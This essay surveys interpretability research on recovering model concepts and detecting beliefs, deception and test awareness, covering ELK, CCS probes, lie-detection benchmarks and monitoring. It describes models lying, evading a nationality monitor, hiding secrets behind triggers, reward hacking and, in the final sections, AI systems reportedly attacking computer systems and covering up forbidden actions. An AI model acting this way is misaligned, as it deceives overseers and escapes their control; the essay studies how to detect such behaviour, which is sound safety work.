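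No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as the hidden variable, since nothing in X₁ remains uncertain once he knows it. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

For example, suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. The table compares three variables that an agent might use.

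| Variable | Does it make the batches independent? | Does either batch reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Roughly, to within about 0.03 |
| Which side came up more often in the first batch | No | Almost always |
| Every flip in the first batch | Yes | No, only the first batch does |

Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who sees only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Their theorem implies that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner. Most of this uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins.

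The winning side is not a natural latent, though. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and "mostly heads" doesn't capture this. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the winning side accounts for less than 1 of them. The bias comes much closer to meeting both conditions, but 1,000 flips can't reveal it exactly, and a rounded bias leaves the batches slightly dependent.

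### Where the guarantee runs out

Many variables are not natural latents. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from either part of the data alone and explains all the dependence between the two parts. If we split a long text in half, we can tell its language, and usually its tone, from either half. But the second half may contain no evidence of a single false claim in the first, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that two agents share a variable for that claim.

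The theorem also applies only if Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the data into parts. The choice of parts matters because measuring a sizeable chunk of gas is enough to find its temperature, while measuring the speed of one molecule gives little information about it.

They must also agree very closely in their predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample with two strings of a million bits each. Alice is almost certain that the strings will be identical, and Bob is almost certain that they will be unrelated, but each allows a one-in-a-billion chance that the other is right. Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit string, while Bob's contains almost nothing. But the KL divergence between their predictions is at most about 30 bits, spread over two million bits of data. A difference that small would barely change the average loss per token,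 which developers use to compare language models.

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it is simple. Bob may use the raw data as the hidden variable, so a model that merely stored its input would satisfy the theorem. We could work out the tone of a text from such a model only by reading the stored text.

Wentworth and Lorell have an informal argument for expecting more than this. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the dependence between parts of the data, so a system with limited capacity should tend to use it to predict one part from another. They also point out that babies learn new words from a few examples, which suggests that babies already have most of the relevant concepts. The argument is plausible for properties that show up throughout a text, but it gives much less reason to expect a shared concept for something rare or confined to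 one sentence.

### One concept or several?

Even if people recognise every variable, it may be unclear which ones are basic. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs find a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. The study compared eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 dictionary entries, all trained on one layer of GPT-2, and two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B.

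Researchers tested whether a smaller sparse autoencoder (SAE) was complete by adding entries to it from a larger one. If the smaller SAE already has the information in an entry, adding that entry makes the reconstruction worse, because the sum counts the information twice. If the information is new, the reconstruction improves. In one GPT-2 SAE, 657 of the 1,536 entries had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768 entries, and adding such entries to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions. One such entry responded to the phrase "make sure".

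To test whether entries could be divided, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the dictionary directions of a large one. It approximated each direction as a sum of about four parts from a list of 2,304. The entry for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts left 45% of the variation in the directions unexplained.

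The sparsity penalty can itself favour blends. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. If a dictionary has one entry for each colour and one for each shape, six in all, a blue square activates two entries. If it instead has one entry for each of the nine combinations, a blue square activates only one, so the penalty is lower. People understand "blue square", but someone who wanted to monitor blue would have to watch three entries.

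Limiting the dictionary to six entries would exclude the dictionary of combinations, but this requires knowing the right number beforehand. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task, and say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

### How many explanations fit one network?

A similar ambiguity arises when researchers try to explain how a network computes its answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logic functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

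One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could check every circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways in total.

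When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation, and choosing the simplest didn't narrow them to one either. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, but the effect levelled off after four functions.

These results probably exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so there are few cases that could expose a wrong explanation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger ones should show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

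They suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. They didn't test whether only one explanation would meet this standard. Several explanations may be acceptable if people only want to predict or control behaviour they have already tested. The ambiguity is more serious for a safety monitor, because explanations that agree on the tested inputs may disagree on new ones.

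### Matching almost any network to any algorithm

Researchers often use a framework called causal abstraction to match an algorithm to a network. They learn an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the hidden state so that one part represents a variable in the algorithm. They then copy that part from the network's run on one input into its run on another. If the algorithm describes the network, the network's output should change just as the algorithm's output does when the variable changes.

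Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test rules out almost nothing if the map can be any invertible function. Under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task. The main conditions are that each hidden state retains all the information in the input, every output is reachable from every layer, and the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

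The difficulty resembles the one in nonlinear ICA, where an unrestricted mixing function lets many false factors fit the data. If the hidden state identifies the input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variable for that input and then choose a new hidden state that produces the output the algorithm requires. Because the map itself is computing the algorithm, we learn nothing about the network from the match.

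Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's variable recorded which of the two people was the giver. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm matched Pythia models perfectly even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task.

Two restrictions made the test more informative. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, the match improved roughly as the model learned the task. When they tested a nonlinear map on names that weren't in the map's training data, it failed. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a map learned from some examples will work on others.

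Allowing only linear maps makes sense if models store their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. But linear maps can also produce false matches, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman but affects nothing else. A direction elsewhere in the model controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

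Suppose the new neuron is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the verb direction is −0.5 for singular and 0.5 for plural. "The man next to the counter" then has the values (−1, −0.5), and the same phrase with "woman" has (1, −0.5). A linear map can treat the diagonal between the two directions as a single feature. Copying this feature from the "woman" phrase into the "man" phrase changes the latter's values to (0, 0.5), so the model predicts "are" instead of "is". The model never uses gender to choose the verb, but the swap makes it look as if it does.

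In this thought experiment, deleting the extra neuron would expose the mistake, because the model's output wouldn't change. Real models have no neuron so clearly idle, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues found similar false features in pretrained models when they tested grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a real feature must pass the swap test, but passing doesn't prove that a feature is real, even with linear maps.

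*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that whether an explanation is unique depends on the model, the question, and which explanations researchers allow. It recommends allowing only explanations that a person could follow step by step, and showing the whole set of explanations that fit instead of reporting an arbitrary one. If every explanation in that set gave a variable the same meaning, an inspector could rely on that meaning without knowing which explanation was right.

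## Can belief or deceptive intent be pinned down?

Someone monitoring a model for danger would most like to know what it believes, whether it intends to deceive, and whether it thinks someone is testing it. The recovery theorems don't directly cover these facts about the model, because they concern the factors that produced the training text.

For example, the toy corpus's truthfulness factor shows whether a text's claims are true, not whether a model that writes a false claim intends to mislead anyone. A model trained on novels and court records may learn a variable for whether a speaker is lying, because this helps predict what the speaker says next. But that variable would describe speakers in texts, and the model might not use it when it deceives someone itself.

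Belief is in one way easier to study than a hidden factor behind data, because developers can read every number in the model. But they have no way to decide which function of those numbers is the model's belief. Several functions may agree on every example that anyone can label.

### Two reporters with the same loss

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. But some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, even though the video doesn't show it.

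The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal variables. They train it on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two very different reporters fit these labels:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault.
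- The human simulator looks only at the plan and the video, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

| Scene | Diamond there? | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it on camera | No | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training set contains only scenes like the first two, both reporters have zero loss, and more scenes of the same kind won't distinguish them. Adding scenes of the third kind would favour the human simulator, because the labels for those scenes are wrong. With 10,000 labelled scenes, 20 of which fooled the labeller, the direct translator would be marked wrong on those 20 and the human simulator on none.

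Developers could stage some thefts and label them correctly. This would exclude a simulator of the ordinary labeller, but not a simulator of someone who knows as much as the people who staged the thefts. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to enrich the training data and find a counterexample to each. Another idea is to reward answers that depend on the predictor's internal state, which the human simulator ignores. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider consistent with the video.

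None of this shows that training would produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and they want a method that works even in the worst case. If the diamond's location is a natural latent, a translation is guaranteed to exist, but the labels still wouldn't ensure that training finds it.

### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without human labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It takes the model's hidden state for each version and subtracts the average state of all the "Yes" or all the "No" versions, so that the last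 word itself stands out less. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over questions of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term pushes one of the two towards 0. The method's answer is "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the better result.

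CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. One model, UnifiedQA, fell in accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS applied to the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to have found information about the correct answers that the model's own answers didn't reflect.

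Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would have this consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question fits the loss perfectly. Let h be any such feature, for example whether the question mentions an animal, with h = 1 for yes and h = 0 for no. Now consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss is

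[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0.

The first bracket is h − h = 0. The second term is also zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. No probe can have a lower loss, and the method's answer for each question is h.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues prove a second theorem. Given any probe and any feature g, they construct a new probe by replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the original probe's answer differs from g. This reverses the sign of the first bracket in the loss, so its square stays the same. The original second term is small only when an output is near 0, so they use a symmetric version, min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)², which also stays the same. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 mean "yes", while 0.1 and 0.8 mean "no", but both pairs have a loss of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The new probe therefore has the same loss as the original,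 and its answer always matches g.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that these theorems resemble the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues. The theorems also have the same limitation, since they show that bad probes exist but not that such probes can be linear or that training finds them.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice, along with two simpler unsupervised methods. One (PCA) computes the main direction of variation in the differences between paired hidden states, and the other sorts those differences into two clusters. In the first experiment, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, processed film reviews, and the methods were used to classify each review as positive or negative. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy fell to chance (50%). The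 simpler methods mostly separated the reviews by the added word instead of by sentiment. CCS often did too, depending on the probe's random starting weights.

The second experiment replaced "Banana" with an opinion, which is more likely to appear in real datasets. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat her view several times to get a similarly clear result. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only which of the words "positive" and "negative" appeared twice, which doesn't require a representation of Alice's beliefs.

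A third experiment left Alice's answer unstated, which made this explanation less likely. The examples in the prompt described her as an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers about companies. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the answer Alice would give, although these probes were accurate on other topics. The simpler methods mostly still gave the correct answer.

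Stricter consistency conditions might exclude random words, but they would be less likely to exclude other people's beliefs. Those beliefs can also be consistent, and representing them would help a model predict internet text. Subtracting the averages removes one prominent feature other than knowledge, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either.

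### Do truth probes carry over?

Most recent work uses statements labeled true or false, which keeps a probe from learning a feature unrelated to truth, such as whether the text contains the word "banana". Researchers train a linear probe on these statements, then test it on a different kind of statement. They usually report the AUROC, which for a lie detector is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and an AUROC near 0 means the probe reliably scores lies below honest answers.

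*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained truth probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". The probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. Probes that detected whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not", would produce this pattern. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence. Truth became decodable only in later layers for arithmetic and for counting which of several cities are in a country.

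Wording can explain some other failures. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier using only the words of statements, with no access to a model. After training on "larger than" statements, it got every "smaller than" statement wrong. On the same test, published probes for Llama-2-13B were right only 7% of the time, and those for Llama-2-70B were right 55% of the time. The larger model's probes seem to have relied less on wording, but they were barely better than guessing.

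*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on one kind worked well on the others, but it barely beat chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on two kinds of lying. In the first, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the second, the prompt asked for a dishonest character's statements, so the researchers counted a true statement as the lie.

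A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, which shows that a general direction exists. But its training data included every kind in the test, so this doesn't show that it would detect a new kind of lie. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used a harder test, training the probe on several datasets and testing it on one that was left out. Training on several datasets improved transfer for all five instruction-tuned models, by 23 to 42 percentage points in the three examples the paper reports in detail. Variety in the labels seems to help, much as varied conditions do in the theory of side variables.

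Ying and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. Pushing its hidden states along a direction specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing them along the general direction made it perform slightly worse. The direction that transfers best may therefore have little influence on how the model chooses its answers.

### Lies and honest answers in the same words

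Whether a model believes a statement is a different question from whether the statement is true. Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models, defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. It takes the model's belief to be whatever the model consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined the benchmark's hardest dataset. In this dataset, a user with harmful intentions asks whether the model knows the answer to a dangerous question, and the model denies knowing an answer it gives elsewhere. The benchmark's standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A similar probe from the middle layer ranked the replies well, but it flagged none of the lies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies.

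Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, so marking every denial as a lie would give an AUROC of 0.916 without looking inside the model. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." On Llama and Qwen, directions built from honest and deceptive role-play separated these replies no better than random directions might. They had only limited success on the other two models.

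They then built a direction based on whether the model knew the answer instead. They asked 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private details of real places, and followed each with the same scripted denial. The difference between the average hidden states for the two sets separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of the four models, barely did so in a third, and failed in the fourth. This is a promising way to detect denied knowledge, but the two sets of questions also differed in topic and form, and a classifier could distinguish them by their text 95% of the time. Even when we know that a model has an answer, we don't know why it withheld it.

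The detectors are still too weak to establish whether a single reply is a lie. Al Zami and colleagues tested six, setting thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. The highest share of lies that any detector caught on any model was 47%. If a detector with those rates checked 100,000 replies, 100 of them lies, it would flag 47 lies and 999 honest replies, so fewer than 5% of the flagged replies would be lies.

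### What could label an intention?

A side variable for deception would have to change whether the model intends to deceive. Researchers have several candidates, but each also changes something else. If deceptive intent and that other property always change together in the labelled data, a probe for one has the same loss as a probe for the other, as with the two reporters.

Instructed lying is the easiest kind of deception to produce. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) places the same factual sentence after an instruction to play either an honest or a deceptive person, trains probes on the difference, and concludes that they detect intent, not content. Using identical sentences rules out many differences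 in content, but the probes could be detecting the instruction itself, which is absent when a model deceives on its own initiative. *Rift* (2026) found that a probe trained on lies from a Qwen model also worked on models from two other families, so the signal is not peculiar to one model, but these lies were also instructed.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that a model playing a deceptive character means to deceive anyone. They are interested in strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, and would stop if the opponent could see the cards.

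A model trained to hide something may mislead without intending to, as an opossum does when it plays dead. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses models that answer wrongly only after a trigger, such as a male first name or a formal greeting. A probe could do well on these models by detecting the trigger. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a model trained to know the user's gender and keep it secret. A denial counts as a lie if the model shows in parallel tests that it knows the gender, but that knowledge may not be active when the model writes the denial. According to Al Zami and colleagues, Cooney and colleagues found that existing models of this type often don't hold the belief they deny. When Cooney and colleagues built models whose beliefs they had checked, detectors that read internal activations did much worse on them, while a judge that read the written reasoning still did well.

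Pressure from a user can make a model lie without being told to, but it can also change what the model believes. In Ying and colleagues' test of agreement with the user, the user claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and stated an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model then switched to that answer. But an expert's opinion is evidence, so the model might have sincerely changed its mind. Smith and colleagues found cases where a prompt seemed to change the model's beliefs, so a reply that looked deceptive was arguably honest.

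Behaviour in other situations can help decide such cases. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. This could be a plan to fool the monitor or just a habit of harsher wording. Researchers could change what the model believes about the monitor and see whether its summaries change, though they would have to be sure they had changed the belief. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that different beliefs can lead to the same behaviour, so even careful tests may not settle the matter.

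Some studies use another model to decide which replies are deceptive. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) used GPT-4o to label each reply as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, then removed the ambiguous ones. This is reasonable when comparing methods, but it excludes the cases where a reliable detector would add most to what a reader can already see. Smith and colleagues think labels taken from a model's written reasoning are better evidence for current models but may not remain so. They also consider using real incidents, and training detectors on simple lies in the hope that they will work on complex ones. They think these approaches help but are not enough.

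The same difficulty affects models designed to be readable. If a developer builds in a variable called "deception" and trains it on instructed lies, the variable may represent obedience to an instruction, even if no other concepts leak into it. Training a model against a readout of its internal state can also weaken the link between that readout and the model's behaviour.

### Does the model think someone is testing it?

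Developers know whether a prompt is a test or real use and can label it accordingly, but the model may believe something different. For example, it may mistake real use for a test. A probe trained on these labels could therefore learn to detect the style of test prompts, whether or not the model infers from that style that it is being tested.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs no such labels. One copy of the language model turns a hidden state into a description in ordinary language, and a second copy turns the description back into a hidden state. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the original state accurately. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente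 and colleagues checked these cases with independent methods.

Rewarding accurate rebuilding doesn't by itself determine what the descriptions mean. If the first copy swapped the words "test" and "real" in every description and the second copy swapped them back, the rebuilt states would be the same. Both copies start as ordinary language models that use words with their ordinary meanings, and training may have no reason to change those meanings. This bias is helpful but guarantees nothing, like the one that aligns VAEs with the true factors, so the independent checks are an essential part of the evidence.

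### Monitoring without a complete explanation

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team now gives more weight to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Such work includes monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its text, and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

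One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable source of information. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators then need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and can't wait for a complete account of the network. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

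Some monitoring doesn't require settling what a model intends. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking (cheating at a task to get a high score) and that probes detect it in real time. Cheating often leaves evidence in an agent's actions, so researchers can check the probes against those actions. Smith and colleagues argue that even an imperfect deception detector would be useful, for example to alert people during safety tests. A monitor that catches 47% of lies could also expose a model that lies often, unless the model keeps telling a kind of lie the monitor always misses.

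That exception is the main argument for continuing to look for guarantees. To estimate how often a monitor misses strategic deception, developers need known examples of it, and Smith and colleagues argue that developers don't have enough. More tests on instructed lies can't provide those examples. A theorem could reduce the need for them by stating conditions on the model and its training under which a readout must track the model's own beliefs. But it would first need a definition of belief that distinguishes what the model takes to be true from what it predicts a person would say. Neither the consistency conditions in CCS nor labels that people can supply with confidence make that distinction.
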